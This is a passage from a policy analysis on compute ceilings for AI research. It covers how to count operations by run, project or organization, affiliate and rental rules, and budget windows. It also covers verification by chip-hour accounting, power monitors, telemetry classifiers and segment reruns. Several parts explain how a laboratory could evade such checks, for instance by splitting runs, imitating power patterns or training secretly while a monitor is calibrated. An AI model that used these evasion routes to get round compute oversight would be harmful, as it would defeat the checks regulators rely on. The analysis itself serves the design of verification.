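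Coordinators also plan the size of the run. When Covenant-72B had fewer participants than expected, Lidin and colleagues extended the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens. A coordinator with a token target can estimate the run's total FLOP and apply for approval before anyone joins.

A coordinator might argue that it never had a complete model to declare. Avraham and colleagues say that no party in their system ever has the full weights, because each participant holds only one part. But in Pluralis-8B, the operator had machines working on every part and saved checkpoints. Even if nobody could assemble the model, the chips would have performed the same number of operations.

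If only the coordinator is responsible for a run, the regulator may be unable to enforce the ceiling when that person is anonymous or lives in a country without one, because it can reach only the contributors within its own borders. It therefore makes sense to give both the coordinator and the contributors duties, while counting the compute only once. The coordinator would need approval for the whole run. Contributors would have to check that a run had approval before joining, perhaps in a public register, and keep a record of their own work. They would be liable for joining an unapproved run that they knew, or could easily have found out, was above the ceiling.

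The rule also needs to define a coordinator, because participants are unlikely to identify themselves as one. The coordinator could be anyone who controls admission, chooses the training data or sets the number of steps, and several people could share the duty. If a network has no such person, for instance because the participants all run public software with fixed settings, each participant could normally calculate the planned total from the model size and the number of tokens in those settings. Participants would then have to stay out of any run that would exceed the ceiling without approval.

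## Counting by run, by project and by organization

Laboratories usually run several experiments at once, so the drafter of a compute ceiling has to decide whether it limits the total operations of one training run, of one project, or of everything an organization does in a given period. The same work can be lawful under one of these counts and far over the limit under another.

Suppose that in one month a laboratory trains the hundred models of its hyperparameter sweep, trains another model five times with different seeds, and trains a checkpoint that it then continues fifty times:

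| Work | Runs | Largest run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter sweep | 100 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Five seeds of one model | 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Checkpoint and its continuations | 51 | 8 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Whole laboratory | 156 | 8 × 10^21 | 4.5 × 10^22 |

No single run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but every project's total does, and the laboratory's total is 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. About 44 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform that much computation in a month.

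A drafter who wanted to allow all of this work could leave a run ceiling at 10^22, but would need a project ceiling of 2 × 10^22 or a monthly budget of 4.5 × 10^22 for the organization. How strict a given number is therefore depends on whether it applies to a run, a project or an organization.

### One run at a time

A run ceiling needs a definition of where a run ends. Under the definition suggested earlier, a run continues as long as training carries on from the same weights, even if it pauses. When training branches, as in the checkpoint family, the ceiling applies to the parent plus one continuation at a time. Together they use 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still lawful.

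A ceiling on each run limits the size of any single test. That matters because some ideas can only be shown to work at large scale, and Scher adds that researchers who need large tests are easier to detect. But a run ceiling doesn't limit the number of tests, so it constrains large and small laboratories very differently.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it divided its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If half of those chips were used for research at 20 percent utilisation, they could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP every 58 seconds, or about 1,500 a day and 10,000 a week. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s need about a week to complete one such run.

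A laboratory can evade a run ceiling by disguising a large run as several small ones, for example by restarting it under a new name or merging models it trained separately. Often it doesn't need to, because it can answer its question with many small runs, which the rule permits.

### One project at a time

A project ceiling limits how much compute a laboratory can use to search for the answer to one question. The drafter has to say which runs belong to that question. A reasonable starting point is the test from the section on sweeps, which is whether the laboratory compares the runs' results.

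Some runs serve more than one project. If the laboratory also used its checkpoint as a baseline in the seed study, the 8 × 10^21 FLOP behind it would count toward both projects. The seed study would rise to 2.8 × 10^22 and the three projects would add up to 5.3 × 10^22, although the chips performed only 4.5 × 10^22 operations. Counting the baseline twice is right for the projects, since the laboratory learned from it in both, but a regulator then can't add up project totals to get the laboratory's total. If shared runs were instead divided among the projects that use them, a laboratory could split one large baseline across ten studies so that only a small part of it counted toward each.

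Other runs belong to no particular project. A team may test new software or try out an idea before it has a question to declare. The laboratory could label such runs "infrastructure", and outsiders would have trouble disputing it. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it estimated OpenAI's compute spending for 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two categories. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years, doubled the $1 billion, and reported a single total of $5 billion for research and development. A regulator who relied on a company's own project labels would have to make similar guesses.

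The other weakness is that the laboratory can split its work. It can declare its sweep as ten questions, as an earlier section showed, and pursue any number of unrelated projects at just under 10^22 FLOP each.

### Barnett's 36 innovations

Barnett provides the most direct evidence on how a ceiling might affect research. Barnett's compute totals for the papers behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are in effect a count by project. The 36 innovations all concern pre-training, and some were first adopted in three earlier models from the same two families. Nine took negligible compute. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their developers could show that they work without training a whole model.

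The published list makes it possible to count how many innovations would have fitted under different caps:

| Cap on a paper's total FLOP | All 36 innovations | The 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 3 |

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half of the innovations examined would still have been possible under a hardware limit of eight H100s, and the same share under a cap at GPT-2's training compute.

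The right-hand column is a reason for more caution, because a cap of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed 23 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 but only one of the eight from that year. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett finds that the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. If the trend continued, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett accepts that caps at that level might then slow progress.

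It is hard to know how much of this growth was necessary. Developers with plenty of compute have little reason to economise, and Barnett's figures measure what they used, not the minimum they needed. He therefore thinks his method overstates the effect of a cap. But his totals also leave out failed experiments and larger follow-up tests, which a real budget would have to cover. This omission understates the effect, and the study doesn't show which error is larger.

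Barnett lists several other limits. The sample comes from open models, so it misses any innovations that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published. It also leaves out post-training, where laboratories have since made much of their progress. Some papers don't report enough to calculate the compute used, and companies may have withheld hardware details. Developers also tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3.

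### Three units in one study

Barnett proposes a cap on each actor's compute per period (such as 10^21 FLOP a month), but captions the main chart as a limit on training runs. The chart shows totals per paper, which fit neither description exactly.

They do say something about a limit on runs. If the runs behind a paper took c₁, c₂, and so on up to cₙ operations, then:

largest of (c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

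If the sum is under the cap, each run is too. A true per-run cap would therefore have allowed every innovation that the table allows at the same level, and possibly more. Barnett doesn't report the largest run for each paper, so the number of extra innovations is unknown, but it could be considerable. In the Step Law study, the total was about 500 times the largest run by the lower of the two estimates given earlier. The study's total would be many times a project ceiling of 10^22, but its largest run would be far below a run ceiling at the same figure.

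No such inequality holds for a budget per actor and period, which could be looser or stricter than a cap on each paper's compute. A team that put its whole allowance of 10^21 FLOP a month into one paper could have finished any of the 24 innovations below 10^22 FLOP within six months. But an organization with several projects would have to split the allowance among them. DeepSeek's five innovations, all from 2024, together used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken 45 years at 10^21 FLOP a month.

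### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Published papers account for only some of a company's experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
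|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest, between 77 and 90 percent, went to experiments, unreleased models and other development work. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they filed to list their shares in Hong Kong. OpenAI's come from press reports of documents for investors, which included a projection for the last quarter of the year.

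The shares are less certain than the totals. Denain and Wu had to assume a utilisation and a price per chip-hour to estimate the cost of a final run. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

A FLOP ceiling counts operations rather than dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations because chips stand idle more often during research than during a final run. If it bought half as many, final runs would account for about 18 percent of OpenAI's research operations instead of 9.6 percent. Experiments and other development work would still use most of the compute. A rule that covered only the runs behind released models would miss that work, and a ceiling on each run would miss any of it done in small runs. A budget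 for the whole organization would cover all of it.

The budget would first have to separate research from inference, the work of running finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. If inference counted, a company with a popular product could use up its research allowance by answering customers' questions. Exempting inference would give the company a reason to label research as inference, and the two can look alike on the chips because generating a customer's answer and generating synthetic training data are the same kind of computation. One solution is to count the compute behind any output that the company later uses for training or for comparing methods, even if a customer asked for it.

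### Affiliates and new companies

An organization's total also depends on which affiliates count as part of it. A drafter could borrow a definition from legislation. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defines an affiliate as a person who controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes a definition that also covers indirect control through one or more intermediaries.

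A periodic budget needs a stricter rule on ownership than a ceiling on experiments does. For experiments, an earlier section suggested presuming that separately incorporated companies are independent. A new subsidiary helps someone evade that kind of ceiling only if it runs part of an experiment, whereas every new company gets its own allowance under a budget. If the budget were 10^22 FLOP a month, the laboratory in the example could split into five companies, give each 9 × 10^21 FLOP of work and lawfully do everything in the table. The drafter should therefore pool the compute of all companies under common control and leave it to the owner to argue for an exception.

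Pooling by control still misses some cases. A company might fund a start-up founded by its former researchers, supply its chips and receive its results while holding a minority of the shares. In such cases, the power to direct the research programme, or an exclusive right to its results, would be a better sign of control than the number of shares.

Pooling can also be too broad when a laboratory belongs to a much larger company with other uses for AI chips, as Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory do. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips. An affiliate rule would make that division irrelevant, but every other Google team that trains models would have to share DeepMind's budget. The problem would be worse at universities. If thirty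 groups at one university each used 10^21 FLOP in a month, together they would use three times a monthly budget of 10^22 FLOP, even if most of the groups had no contact with each other.

If one company buys another halfway through the month, the simplest approach is to pool their operations only from the day of the purchase. If earlier operations were pooled too, two companies that had each used 6 × 10^21 FLOP would exceed a budget of 10^22 FLOP as soon as the purchase went through.

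### Joint projects and rented chips

Three laboratories run one study together, and each contributes 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP applies to each project, the study needs approval because it uses 1.2 × 10^22. If the ceiling applies to each organization's monthly total, each laboratory still has 6 × 10^21 left.

The partners might also set up a joint venture to do the work. New York's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert", according to IRMI, so the venture could count as a developer. That makes sense in a law about who owes safety duties, but under a compute budget it would give the partners a fourth allowance. A better rule would count the operations each partner contributes or pays for against that partner's budget, and apply any project ceiling to the whole study.

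Academic consortia may need different treatment. Based on a summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the New York bill appears not to cover academic research or Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing facilities. A research ceiling could hardly exempt all academic research, since seven innovations on Barnett's list, including FlashAttention and AdamW, came from universities. But it could give each research group in a consortium its own budget, provided the groups choose their work independently.

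Laboratories often rent their chips, although most of these examples assume they own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops its own models, has also begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. If compute were assigned to the chips' owner, Anthropic's experiments on those chips would count against SpaceX's budget. Compute should instead be assigned to whoever decides what the chips run.

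That test is difficult to apply when cloud companies offer fine-tuning as a service, as some do. The customer supplies the data, and the provider trains the model with its own software. The customer chose the experiment, so the operations count towards the customer's budget. If the provider later studies the results of thousands of such jobs to improve its own methods, the jobs become part of the provider's experiment too and should also count towards its budget.

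### Calendar months and rolling windows

A budget also needs a time period, and Barnett suggests two ways to renew the budget. It could reset at regular intervals, or only after auditors confirm that the actor hasn't used it for prohibited work. Requiring an audit gives the regulator more control, but a slow audit would stop lawful research.

If the budget resets on the first of each month, a laboratory can use two months' allowances back to back. Suppose the budget is 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP per calendar month and the laboratory has 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP of work to do. It could do half in the last two weeks of March and half in the first two weeks of April. It would then use 2.25 × 10^22 FLOP in each month and stay within the budget, despite doing all the work in four weeks.

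A rolling window prevents this. On any day, the laboratory adds up its operations over the previous thirty days:

operations from day t − 29 to day t ≤ budget

In this example, the total would pass 2.5 × 10^22 early in April, and the laboratory would have to wait until the first of the March operations dropped out of the window. Counting this way requires more bookkeeping, because a laboratory needs a figure for every day. It also has to plan a long run around work it has already done.

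The rule should count operations on the day the chips perform them. A two-week run that starts on 25 March and proceeds at a steady rate would then fall half in March and half in April. If the rule counted the whole run on its starting date, a laboratory could start a very long run on the last day of each month and begin the next month with a full allowance. If it counted the run when it ended, a laboratory could postpone the count by keeping the run going.

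The length of the budget period also matters. A yearly budget of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and a monthly one of 10^22 allow the same total over twelve months, but the yearly budget lets a laboratory use it all in January. A shorter period keeps the pace more even but can prevent a laboratory from finishing medium-sized work within one period. With 10^22 FLOP a month, the laboratory would need approval to finish its checkpoint study in one month, but not in two.

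### Unused allowance

If a laboratory can carry over unused compute from a monthly allowance of 10^22 FLOP, it can do no experiments for eleven months and use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in the twelfth. This may be acceptable if the ceiling is meant to limit what researchers learn in a year, since the yearly total hasn't changed. It is more worrying if the ceiling is meant to limit capable models, because without a separate limit on each run, the laboratory could use the whole amount in a single run.

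If unused allowance expires, laboratories have a reason to use it at the end of each period on experiments they would otherwise have skipped. A drafter could let them carry over a limited amount, say half a month's allowance, which would remove most of that incentive without permitting a large stockpile.

The choice of unit matters more if allowances can be traded. A laboratory with no experiments planned for the month might sell its allowance to one that has run out. The combined total would stay the same, but research would move towards the organizations with the most money, and people could found companies just to sell their allowances. A ban on transfers is simpler, but it would also have to cover disguised sales, such as a company running another's experiments under its own name.

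Even without trading, a budget per organization does not limit the field's total compute. A hundred independent laboratories with 10^22 FLOP a month each can use 10^24 a month between them, and the total rises with every new entrant.

A limit on hardware avoids several of these problems. Barnett gives the example of a cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, enough for five H100s. At full speed they could perform 1.3 × 10^22 operations in thirty days, and a laboratory can't save idle chip hours for later. The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities works the same way. By MIRI's estimate of their speed, sixteen H100s can perform about 4.1 × 10^22 operations a month, slightly less than the total for the table at the start of this section. However, a hardware limit applies to all computation, so a laboratory that also served customers would have less capacity left for research.

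### Developer tests in New York and California

Two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already set thresholds for the developer as well as the model. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both place additional duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

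New York's RAISE Act originally used a test closer to an organization's compute. According to Cooley, it defined large developers as those whose compute costs exceeded $100 million overall and $5 million for at least one frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed this reliance on compute spending among the differences from California's SB 53. The amendment replaced it with a revenue threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as identical to the one in SB 53.

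Neither law limits how much compute a developer can use, though a developer that meets the revenue test has more obligations to the public and the state. The affiliate clause adds together the companies' revenue but not their computing operations. Revenue is also a poor guide to research, since a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still not count as a large developer.

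Because the test uses figures from the preceding calendar year, a company that first passes $500 million in February doesn't meet it until the following January. This delay may be tolerable for reporting duties, but a compute test based on the previous year's use could be badly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025.

### The case for regulating developers

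Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers and put less weight on individual models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending removes most of the delay that would result from counting only the previous year's spending.

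They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, came from reinforcement learning and from giving the model more time to reason about each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

They also list questions about what to include in a compute count, such as whether synthetic data and failed attempts belong in it. In one of their examples, a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model below the threshold with that design. They ask whether the new model should count as if it were above the threshold, and whether the next one should too if the new model helps to discover it. A test based on the developer avoids these questions, because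 the same company owns all three models.

Some risks come from how a company is run, such as failing to protect an algorithmic secret or vet its employees, and a rule about models would not address them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the business can make a safe product dangerous. Regulators oversee drugs product by product, since a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison fits a research ceiling quite well, because what researchers learn stays with the organization after they delete the models.

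### The case against

Compute has practical advantages that company size lacks. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, and that it is directly tied to hardware that governments may regulate anyway. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that regulators can verify it after training. A company's spending is a much weaker guide to what a particular experiment might produce.

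A spending threshold can also miss capable developers. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent far less than $1 billion on research compute, though the sample text would also count their salaries and other costs. An organization with a better method may need less money than its competitors, and a research ceiling is supposed to slow the development of such methods.

The approach also has a problem of definition. The sample text counts spending on activities with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so a company near the threshold could argue about the aim of each project, much as it could argue about the purpose of a run.

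For a research ceiling, the most important difference is between a trigger and a budget. A trigger of $1 billion only has to separate very large developers from everyone else. Most companies are far from that line, so it seldom matters whether a particular crashed run or batch of synthetic data counts. But laboratories will plan to use nearly all of a budget, so each dispute over what counts will determine whether another experiment can go ahead. The questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid will then come back at the end of every month. Their argument is therefore much stronger for deciding who should report and accept inspections than for deciding how much research each organization may do.

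### A run ceiling with a periodic budget

A drafter can combine the two kinds of limit. Suppose no run may exceed 10^22 FLOP without approval, and no organization may use more than 3 × 10^22 FLOP on research in any thirty days. Each of the 156 runs in the example is within the first limit, but together they use 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the second. The laboratory could do the sweep and the checkpoint study, which take 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP together, and one of the five seeds, but the other four seeds would have to wait.

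The budget removes much of the incentive to argue about what counts as one project. Calling the sweep ten separate questions doesn't change its 1.2 × 10^22 operations, and moving a run to an "infrastructure" account doesn't help if that account also counts toward the budget. The run ceiling stops the laboratory from putting its whole allowance into one large model. The drafter would still need the rules on merged models and continued weights, since the budget alone would let a laboratory build a model of 3 × 10^22 FLOP from smaller pieces. The drafter would also need rules on joint experiments, because independent organizations have separate budgets.

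Because the combination lets laboratories choose their experiments, a tight budget could make published results less reliable. In this example, laboratories would naturally postpone the repeated seeds. A tight budget may also steer research towards saving compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that laboratories short of compute are more willing to try risky ideas that could save a great deal of it. Its example of the resulting innovations is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs. A research ceiling aims to limit this kind of knowledge. However, Barnett's total for MLA is 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, so DeepSeek was short of compute only by the standards of its largest competitors. A budget of 3 × 10^22 FLOP a month would have spread those experiments over more than five months, with no room for anything else.

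How much a budget slows research depends on how quickly extra compute stops helping. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as:

pace = research productivity × (research compute)^ε

The paper sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If the same relationship held inside one laboratory, cutting its monthly compute by 78 percent, from 4.5 × 10^22 to 10^22 FLOP, would slow progress by only about 53 percent. This value of ε is an assumption, and the true value may vary by type of research.

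In the same model, research productivity rises as AI systems improve. With the same compute, research at the most advanced stage goes ten times as fast as it does when AI has only automated coding, so a budget fixed at 3 × 10^22 FLOP would restrain progress less each year. A budget set as a fixed share of all computing capacity would restrain it even less. The model assumes that capacity doubles every six months, so the budget would too, and that growth alone would double the pace of progress every year.

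The drafter also has to choose between one budget for everyone and budgets scaled to each organization's size. On the assumptions used earlier, OpenAI's research chips would use up 3 × 10^22 FLOP in under three minutes, while a university group might not use that much in a year. A single budget would therefore have roughly the intended effect if the aim is to halt frontier research. To only slow it, the regulator could set each budget as a fraction of past use, but then the largest laboratories would keep their lead, and everyone would have a reason to run as many experiments as possible before the baseline year ended.

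Someone would have to revise these numbers regularly. New York's RAISE Act is a possible model because it gives rulemaking authority to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A similar office could lower the run ceiling when better training methods let a laboratory build a stronger model with the same number of operations, and could separately lower the budget when automated researchers improve.

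## Records and checks that a count needs

Every rule suggested so far depends on facts about particular runs, such as which checkpoint a run started from or whether anyone compared its result with that of another run. At first only the laboratory knows these facts, so the regulator needs a record of each run and a way to check it.

### The run record

Scher and colleagues require developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance, supply checkpoints on request, and report any change they make during training. A ceiling that adds small runs together also needs records of each small run, including all hundred in the laboratory's sweep.

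Eight fields would cover the rules in the earlier sections, though each accounting unit needs only some of them:

| Field | Run ceiling | Project ceiling | Organization's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Starting checkpoint | Needed, to join continued runs | Needed | Not needed |
| Code and data versions | For checks | Needed, to recognise exact repeats | For checks |
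| Chips and hours | For checks | For checks | Needed, to place operations in the right period |
| Operations, by type | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Declared purpose | Not needed | Needed | Only to separate research from inference |
| Owner, and who directed the run | Needed for continued runs | Needed for joint experiments | Needed |
| Use of the result | Needed if anyone merges the model | Needed, to find comparisons | Only if customer output later serves research |

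The laboratory can fill in most fields before the run starts, using an estimate for the number of operations and correcting it afterwards. The last field has to stay open because someone may merge or compare the model months later. If the drafter stops counting comparisons after two years, as an earlier section suggested, the laboratory could close the field then.

Software can collect much of this. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used a monitoring program that took readings every second from 756 chips in an academic cluster and matched them to the scheduler's list of jobs. It used less than 0.05 percent of the host processors' time and stored at most 100 megabytes per server per day. A person still has to enter declared purposes and later uses. For very small runs, say below 10^17 FLOP, a daily total per project would probably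 be enough.

### Comparing declared work with chip-hours

A laboratory's records can be accurate but omit a run, so an inspector can look for missing work by comparing the declared operations with what the laboratory's chips could have done. To estimate that capacity, the inspector can start with the register of all large clusters that the MIRI draft requires governments to file and update at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected.

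An operator then has to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 H100s. In thirty days at full rated speed, they could perform 2.57 × 10^23 operations. The laboratory declares the 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP of research from the previous section and 6 × 10^21 FLOP of inference. That leaves a gap of about 2.1 × 10^23, or 21 times a ceiling of 10^22. Most of this gap means little, because chips never reach their rated speed. The comparison is more useful in chip-hours:

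| Step | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 100 chips for 30 days | 72,000 |
| Less declared research, at 40 percent utilisation | 31,600 |
| Less declared inference, at 20 percent utilisation | 8,400 |
| Gap to explain | 32,000 |
| Less ordinary idle time, at 39 percent of all hours | 28,100 |
| Still unexplained | 3,900 |

The idle share comes from Lei and colleagues. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the chips had no program loaded for 24 percent of the time, had one loaded but did almost nothing for 15 percent, and were active for 61 percent. The figures leave out hours when no job had the chip, and such hours might explain the last 3,900. Lei and colleagues caution that their cluster does not represent industry, where chips may be busier.

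If the inspector accepts the laboratory's claim of 28,100 idle hours without checking it, those hours could hide 4 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, which is four times the ceiling. This matters less under the MIRI draft, because its chip checks are mainly meant to detect large-scale training and 4 × 10^22 FLOP is only 4 percent of the Strict Threshold. Inspectors enforcing a research ceiling have to detect much smaller amounts with the same instruments.

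Article VII of the draft requires operators to switch chips off if officials can't get enough assurance about how the chips are used. Applied strictly to a ceiling of 10^22, that provision could shut down a laboratory that had done nothing wrong except leave chips idle.

Electricity readings can reduce the gap. In one job that Lei and colleagues recorded, a chip drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but idle. An inspector with a meter on each chip could probably accept idle time with no program loaded. Idle time with a program loaded would still account for 10,800 hours, enough for 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP if nobody checked it.

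### Three ways to account for the hours

The assumed utilisation matters as much as the idle time. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and they describe three ways to deal with this variation.

One risk is that the inspector assumes the declared work ran more efficiently than it did. If the inspector assumes 50 percent efficiency for the research in this example, the research accounts for only 25,300 hours instead of 31,600. The 6,300 unexplained hours would be enough for 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so an honest laboratory with mediocre software would appear to have room for a hidden experiment. Accepting the laboratory's own figure is also risky. If the laboratory claimed 30 percent while achieving 40, it could hide 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

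In the second method, the inspector estimates the operations from electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work this could miss on Nvidia's A100. Because the energy per operation varies widely, a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity, and their cautious upper bound is 116 percent. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including reruns of the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9 percent. If that bound applied to the 100 H100s, up to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP of hidden work a month could still go undetected.

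The third method compares each workload's power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to imitate that pattern using fewer chip-hours.

### Telling training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in readings can reveal hidden training. They used nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, and did not look at the model or data. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of chip, and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

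The method also needs counters that the operator can't falsify. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) points out that current chips provide little trusted telemetry and explores timing and memory measurements as an alternative.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 during permitted work, then monitored it for anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100 chips would produce about 8,000 false alarms a month, though one alarm is a weak basis for estimating a rate.

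The result also depends on what the chip is doing during the first recording. Inspectors who forget to record idle time will notice, because the monitor will sound an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip is idle. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with known training, which exposes some but not all of these failures.

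Meters could also cover a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in simulated power data. They detected at least 96 percent of runs when the operator didn't try to hide them. But large batches of inference can have a similar rhythm, and the method doesn't show which run produced the signal or how large that run was.

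That is a serious limit for a research ceiling, which lets laboratories train models as long as the total stays small enough. Knowing that a chip is training doesn't show whether the run was recorded. A study like Bangera and Gupta's, which only runs finished models, would look like ordinary inference.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

To check that a declared run happened as described, an inspector can repeat parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes a procedure along these lines:

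1. The laboratory divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, with a list of the data used.
2. It computes hashes of these files and publishes a combined hash. (A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes.)
3. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier will check.
4. The verifier repeats those segments and measures how far the results are from the saved weights.

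The laboratory doesn't have to store everything. After each pass through the data, it can keep the drawn segments and delete the rest.

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of missing every false one is roughly:

(1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the segments were false, 44 checks would miss them all about 1 percent of the time. For a run of 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 1,000 segments, those checks would take about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. But if someone joins parts of two real runs and presents them as one, only the segment at the join may be false, and 44 checks would have a 4.4 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore favour tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

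Chips introduce small random differences, so the verifier cannot expect exact agreement and has to allow a margin. Experiments on similar hardware could help to set that margin.

Reruns also protect the chip-hour comparison. A laboratory could hide a run by declaring work it never did, for example by claiming to have run the same job five times. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicates and requiring them to be rare. That would penalise laboratories that honestly repeat runs with new seeds, so rerunning a segment from each repeat would be better under a research ceiling.

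### Tracing a checkpoint to its parents

The same hashes can show where a model came from. The regulator compares the hash of a run's starting checkpoint with the hashes of public models and of checkpoints saved by earlier runs. If it matches a checkpoint from an earlier run, the regulator repeats the check for that run, and continues until it reaches a public model or a run that started from random weights. In the earlier example of twelve consecutive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, the starting hash of each run after the first would match the final hash of the previous run, even if the laboratory gave the runs different project names.

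A laboratory could break the match by changing a single parameter. The regulator would then have a checkpoint with no matching parent and could ask for an explanation. If the laboratory claims that it started from random weights, it should be able to show how it generated them. The regulator could, for example, require the laboratory to use a seed that the regulator supplies.

Rerunning the first segment would test that claim, because training from the declared weights should lead to the next saved checkpoint. *OVIG* (2026) describes a replay method that ties the sequence of saved states to the declared starting checkpoint and the final one. To cover distillation, the data field also has to name any model that generated training material.

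### Research plans, code review and Scher's catalogue

Since the runs in a sweep share no weights, the regulator also needs evidence of what the researchers planned and compared. In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms that could help to verify limits on AI research: 8 for finding covert projects, 12 for declared organizations, 5 for checking chip use, and 3 for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Several would also help with a count:

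| Mechanism | Use in a count | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Records, disclosed on request | Supply the run record | Precedent in chemical weapons inspections |
| Signed statements from several employees | Confirm that the records are complete | Easy to introduce, weak against a capable evader |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reveal missing runs | Available now |
| Advance registration of research plans | Fixes the grouping of runs before the results | Precedent in medical research |
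| AI-assisted code review | Finds shared checkpoints and comparisons | Tools exist for bugs and need adapting |
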